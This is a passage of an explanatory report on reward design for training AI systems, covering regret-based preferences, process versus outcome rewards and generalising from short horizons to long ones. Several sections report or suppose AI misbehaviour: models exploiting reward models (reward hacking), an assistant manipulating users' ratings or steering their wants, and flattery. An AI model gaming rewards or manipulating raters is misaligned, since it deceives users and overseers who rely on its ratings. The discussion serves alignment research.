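The same confusion may explain why developers commonly train chatbots to earn a high score for each reply as if the conversation ended there. If the score is a reward, this training ignores everything the reply leads to. If it is an advantage, ignoring later turns is correct, because the rater has already taken them into account. A rating of one reply about revising for an exam could then reflect a preference about the exam itself, six months away.

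Knox and colleagues prefer this second interpretation, partly because regret fitted people's choices better in the delivery game. But chatbot raters have no map showing where a conversation could lead, and the advice they are rating can distort their forecasts. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations, so its success doesn't show which one is right.

### A regret-based method for language models

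Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, built a training method called RePO around the idea that people judge an unfinished argument by how they expect it to continue. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores each step by how much more likely the new model is to write it than the starting model. RePO adds a term for what comes next. It estimates the regret of step o_t as

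−α [log(π(o_t)/π_ref(o_t)) + average of log(π(o)/μ(o)) over the later steps o],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, μ is the model that wrote the answer and α is a constant. The probabilities all depend on the text so far. A step therefore gets a better score if the new model is also likely to continue the way the answer did.

With a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, RePO had a win rate of 36.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following general instructions, compared with 23.9% for DPO. But KTO, which learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels and doesn't model regret, reached 34.7%. KTO also beat RePO on a second test, Arena-Hard, with both the small model and a larger one. RePO clearly improved on DPO, but the improvement may not come from modelling regret.

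Kim and colleagues also tested unfinished reasoning more directly. They cut off the end of correct solutions to maths problems and added training comparisons that favoured the complete versions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised DPO's score with the small model from 72.6% to 77.7% but left RePO's almost unchanged at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already contains the preference for finished reasoning that DPO has to learn from data. However, in their main results they report a score of 77.3% for DPO without the extra data, and measured from that figure the gain would be only 0.4 percentage points.

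None of these tests used human raters. Other language models produced the general preference data and judged the answers, and the maths comparisons ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. The results show that the method can train a capable model, but they don't show that people judge text by regret.

### Asking people to take the longer view

A developer can try to influence how people judge clips instead of guessing how they do it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with the delivery game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

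| Method | People per group | Moved towards partial return? | Moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | yes | no |
| Changing the question | 9 | slightly | no significant change |

Showing people the figures worked but isn't practical, since a developer who could calculate them wouldn't need people's preferences. Training people in one game and testing them in another is closer to real use. Those trained to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method, which may be why the training didn't carry over. But even untrained people followed regret more closely than people trained to use partial return followed partial return. People seem to consider what could happen after a clip ends without being told to, and may do it better by intuition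 than by calculation.

Changing the question had unpredictable effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, asking about better decision-making again made no significant difference. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people's answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers designed that question to encourage a different kind of judgement. Even the significant results are less certain than they appear, because the statistical tests compared individual answers, and in the smaller groups all the answers came from nine or ten people.

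Training people to judge behaviour the way the software assumes they do doesn't always improve what the software learns. People trained to judge by partial return did so very consistently, but their answers produced worse driving than the untrained group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. A developer who asks only about immediate outcomes may get clearer answers but lose information about what the behaviour leads to.

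### Judging where a clip ends

The Atari experiments show that people can use this information when judging a very short clip. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it has little success to learn from. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing, even when the clip ended before the agent got past. Agents trained on these judgements did better than agents trained by one common algorithm on the game's real score.

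Clips of the same length worked badly in Qbert, where the agent never beat the first level. Enduro raters could easily see that getting closer to the car in front was a step towards passing it, but a second or two of Qbert may not show the purpose of a move. A longer clip helps in Qbert because the rater can see some of what she would otherwise have to predict.

In the student's case, raters still have to forecast much of the outcome. Her two weeks differed in regret by 3. If a rater's forecasts of the exam add noise of scale 10, the rater will prefer the better week only 57% of the time. More raters can make up for that noise, but not for a shared mistake, such as the belief that cramming in the last week works just as well. A teacher who has prepared many students for the exam could judge a week of revision quite well, but a student taking the exam for the first time might have to see the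 whole six months.

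## Rewarding the final outcome or each step

A developer training the study assistant could ask a teacher to score each week of revision, or could reward the whole six months according to the exam grade. The weekly scores would be process rewards, given for each step, while the grade would be an outcome reward, given only for the final result. Language model developers have faced this choice mostly with maths problems, where software can check the answer instantly.

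### One reward for many steps

Suppose a model attempts problems that take ten steps and gets each step right 90% of the time. If any wrong step ruins the answer, the model solves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the problems. The developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, without checking the steps. Working out which steps deserve the credit is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, calls it the main bottleneck in training models both to reason and to act as agents.

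Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, does little to separate good steps from bad ones within a solution. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes every word of the right solutions more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. A failed solution in this example contains about 1.5 wrong steps on average, so training also discourages eight or nine good steps.

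The method works because these errors in assigning credit average out over many solutions. A solution succeeds 39% of the time when step three is right and never when it is wrong, so training favours the right version of step three, although any single solution is a poor guide.

If a task takes 300 steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed about once in 50 trillion runs, so it would have no successes to learn from. To succeed 35% of the time, it must get 99.65% of its steps right. A failed run then contains, on average, about 1.6 wrong steps and more than 298 good ones, and all of them receive the same penalty. Real agents can often repair their mistakes, but they still receive one reward for many decisions.

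### Where step rewards come from

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, and to stop at the first mistake. The researchers collected about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions, and accepted only labellers who agreed with them on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

Step labels contain more information than a label on the final answer. A labeller who looks for the first mistake in a ten-step solution has eleven options (one of the ten steps, or no mistake), so the label gives up to 3.5 bits, compared with one bit for "right" or "wrong". With 300 steps it gives up to 8.2 bits, but the labeller may have to read all 300.

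Software can also estimate a step's value using only the correct final answer. It takes the solution up to that step, has a model finish it several times and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) used 15 solutions per question and 8 continuations per step. If each solution has ten steps, that is 1,200 continuations per question.

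Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. If a bad step cuts the chance of success from 60% to 40%, the number of successful continuations will not fall 28% of the time. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) still used eight in one of its comparison methods, so computation evidently remains a constraint. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the computation with a divide-and-conquer search. Testing the middle of a failed solution first shows which half contains the first mistake, so if every check were correct, finding it would take about four checks for ten steps and nine for 300. For an agent, however, every continuation may require restoring a website or a set of files to an earlier state.

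### The early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared the two approaches on school maths problems. One version of the model learned from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The two versions got the final answer wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time respectively.

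Their reasoning differed more. When the outcome-trained model got the right answer, its solution contained a faulty step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the other model. In one faulty solution, the model correctly multiplied six by two to find how many face masks someone uses in two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed. The figures are 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

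Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model can learn to judge steps from outcome labels. They trained one to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its scores matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training the outcome-based model against this reward model, instead of directly against the answers, cut its reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%.

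Six months later, Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4, with harder problems and far more step labels. For each problem, they took many solutions and picked the one that a reward model scored highest. With the reward model trained on step labels, they picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. The reward model trained on outcomes did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent exams, the scores were 72.9% for step labels, 63.8% for outcomes and 61.3% for the most common answer.

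These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models. They trained the small models on the same solutions, with either step or outcome labels supplied by the large step-trained model. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The trend also suggested that a few step labels are about as effective as many outcome labels, which would explain why Uesato and colleagues had found similar final-answer errors.

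Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model trained on step labels was better at judging finished solutions than one trained on outcome labels. They didn't use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show which kind of reward would make that model better at solving problems.

### DeepSeek's return to outcomes

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a solver on outcomes at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for right answers and for using the required format. Software compared the model's maths answers with known ones and ran its programs on test cases. R1-Zero's success rate on AIME, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

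R1-Zero also learned to check its work, although its training did not reward checking. Its solutions became longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning, whether for outcomes or for steps. It had found that in long training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining either kind of reward model would take more computing power and complicate the process. DeepSeek gave up on step rewards in particular after an early attempt failed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons, which are that in general reasoning it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

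R1-Zero's success is consistent with Lightman and colleagues' results. During training, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as Lightman's labellers had marked, and software graded them all. When solutions are this easy to check, a developer can make up for a less informative reward with more attempts. DeepSeek didn't test what the same number of good step labels would have achieved.

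DeepSeek did reward one feature of the process when it trained the second model, R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to follow.

According to Zhang, reinforcement learning for language models increasingly relies on outcome rewards, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed reasoning abilities similar to R1's. Process reward models still have other uses. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* uses one to find the weakest step in a solution so that the language model can rewrite everything from that point.

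### What outcomes can reveal in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome rewards are not fundamentally less informative when a system learns from a fixed set of records. Each record describes a run of H steps and its total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner looks for a step-by-step reward function whose sums best match the recorded totals. It uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, and then applies any standard method that needs them. Leaving out constants, its error in valuing a new strategy is at most

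H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of records, |R| is the number of reward functions it considers, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and C measures coverage.

Coverage describes how well the records represent what the new strategy would do. C is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the new strategy takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded runs did. Suppose the records come from students who tossed a coin each evening to decide whether to revise, and the new plan is to revise every evening for 180 days. If an evening's value depends only on the date and on whether the student revises, half the records show revision on any given date, and C is 2. But the chance that a given student revised on all 180 evenings is about 1 in 10⁵⁴. Earlier analyses generally needed records of whole runs like those the new strategy would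 produce, but Jia and colleagues showed that coverage of the separate steps is enough.

This is surprising because errors in the step rewards could cancel out. A learner might overrate the first 90 days, underrate the last 90 by the same amount and still match every total. The proof relies on students who reach the same situation on day 90 by different routes. What they do next doesn't depend on how they got there, so their first and second halves occur in many combinations. If the error in the first half varied among these students, the errors in some combinations wouldn't cancel, and the learner's totals wouldn't match. An error that is the same for all of them can remain, but it cancels for the new plan too.

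"No harder" is a loose claim here, because Jia and colleagues ignore differences that grow as a power of the number of steps. To keep their bound constant, the number of records must grow with the cube of the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 300 therefore multiplies it by 27,000, although the true requirement may be much lower. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies a different setting, in which a verifier learns to spot errors in chains of reasoning. It estimates that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Both results can be true, but a factor of 20 would matter to a developer.

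Coverage fails completely if the new strategy does something that never appears in the records. If no student ever revised on a Friday, neither weekly scores nor exam grades can show what Friday revision is worth. For a language model, the situation at each step is the whole text so far, so coverage of steps amounts to coverage of whole runs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes their guarantee almost useless for long texts. R1-Zero had a more practical kind of coverage, since the model it started from already solved some of the problems.

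The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that gathers its own data as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found an algorithm for this setting that needs a number of runs proportional to H³, provided that there is enough overlap between the situations different strategies lead to. But they also constructed tasks in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on when rewards are given for outcomes, and only as the square of that number when they are given for each step. These tasks have just two steps, so their length can't explain the exponential growth.

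Some developers use continuations to estimate the chance of success after each step, then reward the step with that estimate. Jia and colleagues found that this encourages a model to keep adding steps while that chance is high. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving a problem. If it restates the problem ten times, its chance stays at 80% and it earns 10 × 0.8 = 8, while a correct four-step solution earns at most 4. Rewarding the change in the chance of success avoids this, because restating the problem then earns nothing and completing the solution earns 0.2.

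### Why long runs are noisy

A model may use 30,000 tokens (words and word fragments) on a hard competition problem. By Zhang's figures, an agent that fixes software often takes 20 to 100 turns and uses 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang roughly estimates that with 100 turns and one final reward, the signal about each action is 100 times weaker relative to the noise than with a single turn. But later in the survey he rejects any universal rule based on length alone, because the noise also depends on how the agent's choices vary and relate to each other.

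For example, when an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the choice adds noise to the training update in proportion to p(1 − p). A coin toss adds 0.25, while a choice made with 99.9% certainty adds only 0.001. If the choices are independent, a run of 300 coin tosses adds 75 in total. A run with ten coin tosses and 290 near-certain choices adds 2.8, barely more than the 2.5 from the ten coin tosses alone. In this example, noise depends on the number of uncertain choices, and a long run may contain few of them.

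Some difficulties of agent training would remain even without noise, because the records leave out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same conditions. Suppose an agent resends a request whenever a server is busy, never resends it otherwise, and always succeeds. A developer can't tell from the log whether resending helps, does nothing or does harm. Zhang proves that in such cases even the sign of an action's effect can be impossible to determine from logs alone, however many there are. A developer who can restore the server to its earlier state and try both actions can find out whether resending helps, even if the task takes hours.

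Several methods that assign credit more finely have produced measurable gains, which Zhang reports.

| Method | What it does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| SPRO | scores a reasoning step by how much removing it lowers the chance of a right answer | 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO |
| CARL | updates the agent only on decisions where it was uncertain | equal performance with 72% fewer updates |
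| AgentPRM | learns to predict success from each turn, without running continuations | 8 times the sample efficiency of continuation-based labels |
| TARL | asks a language model to judge each turn | over 6% more tasks passed on a test of tool use |

Each method had its own tasks and baseline, so these figures can't be used to rank them. CARL's result fits the coin-toss example, since most of what an agent can learn comes from its uncertain decisions. But in another study, RAGEN, agents that learned from final rewards alone began repeating the same safe actions.

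### Goals that nobody can check

Nearly all these successes involve checkable goals, meaning that someone can reliably and easily tell whether a finished result meets them. A maths answer, for example, can be compared with the known one. No similar check exists for a good essay, so DeepSeek still had to use a learned reward model for writing and general questions. It used another of its language models to compare pairs of answers, kept 66,000 comparisons with a clear winner and trained the reward model on them.

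DeepSeek could use preference rewards only briefly. R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 rounds, but R1 trained on preference rewards for only the last 400 rounds of its final stage, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. In one experiment, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming.

The brief training still seems to have helped. Over the final stage, R1's score on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62% to 88%, while its AIME score rose by less than two points. One language model supplied the preferences and another judged the AlpacaEval answers, so some of that gain may reflect biases the two models share. But R1 was also popular with people, tying for first place in January 2025 in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models.

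How long DeepSeek could train depended more on whether the goal was checkable than on the length of the work. It could train for thousands of rounds on competition solutions, which can run to tens of thousands of words, but for only a few hundred on judgements of ordinary chatbot answers, which take far less time to read.

Even when a goal can be checked, checking it can take a long time. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the evaluations took too long, and R1 improved only modestly over the company's previous model on those tasks. The student's exam grade is a more extreme case, since it is easy to read but takes six months to arrive. Even then, it may be impossible to check whether those months were a good use of her time.

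Developers can make an uncheckable goal easier to judge by dividing it into parts. For a long research report, a rubric might ask whether every figure has a source and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Rubric-Grounded RL, a method Zhang mentions, uses these structured verdicts as rewards. Another method, by Wei and colleagues (2025), checks an agent's turns automatically where possible, such as when it runs code, and has a language model judge the rest, such as planning. This mixture worked better than using either kind of reward alone. Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise books in stages, so that people could judge short pieces without reading a whole book.

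Such methods can make judgements more consistent, but they don't make it possible to check whether the goal was met. A report can satisfy every item on a rubric and still miss the one fact that would have changed the reader's decision. DeepSeek's experience also suggests that if a language model applies the rubric, the model being trained will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses over a long training run.

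### Judges and shortcuts

Someone who scores each step rewards what looks right to them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. A developer can reward the finished layout for its size and power consumption without knowing how to design one, but scoring each design decision requires an expert, who might reject an unfamiliar idea that works. DeepSeek likewise gave R1-Zero no human solutions to imitate at the start, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

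A model can also learn to earn high step scores without solving the problem. If a solution's score is the sum of its step scores, many safe, high-scoring steps can outweigh one fatal error. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, instead scores a solution by its worst remaining step, so adding safe steps doesn't raise the score.

Defenders of step rewards reply that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts that nobody sees. The face-mask solution, for example, earned full marks. Uesato and colleagues worry more about an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction, since it could gradually steer people towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If users judge each action when the assistant takes it, changing their later preferences doesn't raise the reward for that action, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to change them. Christiano's approval-directed agents rely on a similar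 idea. But users still have to recognise manipulative actions, and those who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o apparently didn't.

Maths probably makes this disagreement look smaller than it is. Uesato and colleagues point out that faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in maths, so rewarding answers also improves the reasoning. In other fields, manipulation may be an effective way to get a good rating. Step rewards based on continuations wouldn't prevent this. Although they don't depend on what a person thinks of each step, they will give a manipulative step a high score if manipulating the user tends to end in a high rating.

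Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome rewards where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process rewards elsewhere. DeepSeek's choice of outcome rewards for maths and code fits this rule. The exam grade is reliable but not complete. An assistant rewarded for the average grade of the students who sat the exam could raise that average by persuading weaker students to drop out. A teacher who read its weekly advice would notice this at once, but might also mark down an unfamiliar revision method that works.

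## Generalising from short horizons to long ones

In six months, a teacher can give the study assistant 26 weekly scores, while the student's exam produces one grade. With so few long-run results, a developer might train the assistant on tasks that take an hour or a week and hope that it also does well on tasks that take a year. This would work only if the assistant could plan for a distant result and aimed at the result the student wants, rather than at whatever earned good scores on the short tasks.

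### The debate between Ngo and Christiano

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways advanced AI might go wrong. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure", and whatever is harder to measure slowly loses out. For example, a city could reduce reported crimes without reducing actual crime. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. Ngo questioned the first scenario in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, and Christiano replied in the comments.

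Ngo expects developers to train systems to reason well on quick tasks and then use them on slow ones, because tasks whose results take months are too slow to train on in bulk. But he argues that a slow task is usually a different task, not a longer version of the same one. Adding to someone's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them things, while doing it over a year might mean original scientific research. Similarly, reducing reported crime over the next hundred minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years.

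A system trained on the short version of such a goal would therefore have no obvious long version to pursue. Ngo thinks systems will carry over a broader motive to follow instructions, because developers can supply enough varied examples to teach it. The system would follow a year-long instruction for the same reason it followed a ten-minute one, and this motive need not favour goals that are easy to measure. He allows that prediction may be an exception, since it is much the same activity at any horizon.

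Christiano agrees that systems might learn to follow instructions over long periods, but objects that they could learn either to do what the person wants or to do what the person would rate highly. On short tasks that people can judge well, the two lead to almost the same behaviour. Both are equally unfamiliar to the system over a year, so the difference between short and long tasks doesn't tell us which one it will learn. An assistant that aimed at ratings could extend its horizon successfully without learning what a student wanted. It might spend six months on a weak study plan and then persuade her that her disappointing grade was the best she could have hoped for.

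Ngo concedes that ratings reward the wrong aim whenever a system can fool the rater. But he points out that a system is bad at fooling people for most of its training. It also reads people's instructions directly but may never observe the reward, so he thinks it would more naturally form goals about what people intend. Christiano replies that models already seem to respond to quirks in how people label their work. Neither treats the matter as settled. Christiano often argues against pessimists that the chance of good generalisation is at least 25% or 50% if people really try, and is also willing to argue against optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%.

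They also disagree about how much long-run training there will be. Christiano expects developers to push towards longer horizons because the short versions of many tasks, such as maximising someone's wealth over the next hundred minutes, are useless. He thinks a developer could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, but he also sees a close to even chance that useful long-run training will be far too expensive. He also points out that going from one second to one month lengthens the horizon by six orders of magnitude, while going from one month to two years adds only about one more.

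### Training feedback and deployment feedback

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction Ngo draws between training feedback and deployment feedback. Training feedback has to be cheap because training needs a lot of it. Deployment feedback only has to show whether a finished system is doing a good job, so each judgement can be slow and expensive. One participant in the discussion suggested that it could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as training feedback. For example, a developer might train the study assistant on ratings given after a week, then pay education researchers to follow its students for several years.

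Ngo argues that an assistant that has never trained on the researchers' findings has had no practice at gaming them. If it does well on both the weekly ratings and the long study, there are few explanations other than that it does what students want. Christiano replies that developers will keep changing their training methods until their systems do well on deployment feedback, so they are also selecting systems using this feedback. Ngo thinks this selection is too slow to matter much. If a developer tries ten assistants and keeps the one with the best long-run results, the choice contains at most 3.3 bits of information. By comparison, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million graded solutions.

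Christiano uses a hypothetical to show that a longer horizon can be a problem even without gaming. Developers train systems on people's evaluations after one week and judge deployed systems by evaluations after one year, but people really care about how they would evaluate the systems after a hundred years. He thinks this is much better than the actual situation, because all three are the same kind of measurement. Even so, he sees a significant chance of systems that work well over a year but not indefinitely.

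The developer in this example could wait a year to find out whether training on one-week evaluations produces good one-year results, but nobody could check the hundred-year evaluations in time to use the answer. Ngo responds that the system only has to avoid becoming misaligned enough to cause a disaster, not stay perfectly aligned for ever. He thinks a system used mainly for separate tasks would have to be badly misaligned before it carried out a systematic plan to deceive people.

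A developer may also be able to use a system that pursues only short-term reward to achieve a long-term goal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and is rewarded as soon as the person approves it. If the person can recognise good steps, even ones they couldn't have thought of, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that really lead to the billion dollars. A teacher could guide six months of revision in the same way, by reviewing the assistant's advice each week.

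Step-by-step approval only works if someone can tell at the time whether a step is good. Otherwise, as Carlsmith notes, the person gets plans that look good but fail. He expects many developers to train systems on long-term goals anyway, partly because people want long-term results and step-by-step approval may not be competitive.

### Learning from later predictions

One technical way to extend short-run feedback is temporal-difference learning, in which a model learns from its own later predictions instead of waiting for the final result. Let V(s) be the predicted final result in situation s, and let s′ be the next situation. With no rewards along the way and no discounting, the rule is

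V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)],

where α is the share of the gap that each update closes. At the last step, the real result replaces V(s′).

Suppose the study assistant predicts how a student will rate her plan, from 0 to 10, after the exam. It predicts at the start, after two months and after four months, and all three predictions begin at 5. Three similar students then follow the plan one after another, and each rates it 9 after the exam. With α = 0.5, the predictions change as follows.

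| | At the start | After two months | After four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any student | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After the first student | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| After the second student | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| After the third student | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

The first student's rating changes only the four-month prediction, and the starting prediction doesn't move until the third student. With more students, all three predictions would approach 9. In this example, the assistant would have learned faster by moving every prediction halfway towards each final rating, which would have raised all three to 8.5.

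The method is more useful when a new plan leads to a familiar situation. Once the assistant has learned that students who are on schedule after four months usually end up satisfied, it can raise its prediction for a new plan as soon as students following it reach that point, without waiting for their exams. As with surrogates in A/B tests, this assumes that being on schedule after four months captures everything about the plan that affects the final rating.

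The chain of predictions also has to end in a real long-run result. If no student ever rated her plan after the exam, all the predictions would stay at 5 and agree with each other. If the chain ended with a rating after one week, the assistant would learn to predict that rating rather than the one after the exam. Temporal-difference learning therefore still needs long-run feedback, which it spreads to earlier moments.

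Christiano mentions a version in which a model predicts what its own judgement will be in one minute. Such short-range predictions are easy to train, but small errors in the same direction accumulate when the predictions are chained. If each prediction were 0.01 points higher than the next, the first prediction in a week-long chain would be about 100 points too high.

### Reaching distant goals

Another approach relies on the fact that some long tasks consist of short ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze. An agent has horizon generalisation if training on nearby goals also makes it better at reaching distant ones.

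They link this to planning invariance, which means that an agent takes the same action whether its goal is the final destination or a waypoint on the best route. For example, someone walking to a station across town sets off in the same direction as they would if they were only going to a bridge on the way.

Agents can get this property from the way they measure distance. Let d(s, g) be the distance from situation s to goal g, based on how hard g is to reach. It may differ from the distance back, as it does on a steep hill. If the distances always satisfy

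d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

then a detour through w can't be shorter than the best direct route. Myers and colleagues proved that an agent that always takes the action leaving the smallest distance to its goal can be planning-invariant. If it also acts perfectly whenever the goal is close, it acts perfectly however far away the goal is.

The proof works by repeatedly doubling the horizon. Suppose the agent handles every goal within 10 steps perfectly. A goal 20 steps away has a waypoint about halfway, and the agent's first move towards the goal is the same as its move towards the waypoint, so that move is correct. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent therefore handles goals within 20 steps, and then 40, 80 and so on.

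The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at all nearby goals from every starting point, and that the long routes don't pass through situations missing from its training. Planning invariance alone isn't enough, because an agent that moves at random behaves the same way towards a waypoint as towards the final goal, but rarely reaches either.

Real agents also lose some accuracy each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues use η for the share of successes that remains after each doubling. When η is at least one half, the number of goals within range grows at least as fast as the success rate falls, so the agent's total "reach" has no limit. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for several agents with an ordinary measure of distance and about 0.8 for one designed to satisfy the inequality.

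Unlimited reach doesn't imply a high success rate at any given distance. A year is about 5.7 doublings of a week, so with an η of 0.8, an agent that never failed at one-week goals would succeed at about 28% of one-year goals. With an η of 0.5, it would succeed at about 2%.

The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some ability carried over, but no method generalised perfectly. The agent designed to satisfy the inequality again retained more of its success than the standard one in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, in tests at distances of up to 50 metres.

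Ngo's example of scientific research doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since a year of research involves situations that never arise in a ten-minute lesson. Six months of revision comes closer, because many of the weeks are alike. But the theorem doesn't address Christiano's concern, because the robots received exact goals and anyone could measure whether they had reached them. Myers and colleagues leave to future work the extension to goals that people express through language or preferences.

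### Simulating later turns

Raters who judge one reply at a time may prefer a chatbot that guesses what the user meant to one that asks a useful question. Developers can lengthen the horizon by simulating what happens after a reply. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user and continue the conversation from each possible reply, then rewarded replies by how well the simulated conversations went.

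On three simulated tasks, this method improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the comparison methods. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%. Asking a question early can evidently save the user work later, and a reward based on single replies may miss that benefit.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained models on comparisons between whole conversations. In one of their environments, a model plays a teacher who guides a student through a topic. Their method did better than the usual approach of training on preferences about single turns.

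Both methods lengthen the episode but hardly change the outcome delay. A simulated conversation about a study plan could show whether the student will need to ask for a simpler timetable. But it ends before she starts revising, so it can't show whether the timetable works unless the developer also simulates the following months.

### The length of tasks that agents complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, it was about 110 minutes.

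METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times as long as o3's horizon.

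The exact horizon lengths are less certain than the trend. METR had warned that its earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the update added much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

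METR's time horizons are closest to episode length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they describe how long a task takes a person, and that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a long task has to be a connected piece of work. But software could score most of METR's original tasks as soon as an agent finished, so even the longest of those had almost no outcome delay.

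The rapid growth shows that agents have become much better at long tasks, but it doesn't show that they learned this from short ones, because their developers may have trained them on longer tasks too. To measure horizon generalisation as Myers and colleagues did, researchers would need to know how long the longest tasks in each model's training were.

Agents do worse when success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that agents performed substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring.

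*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

### Length and kind of work at OpenAI

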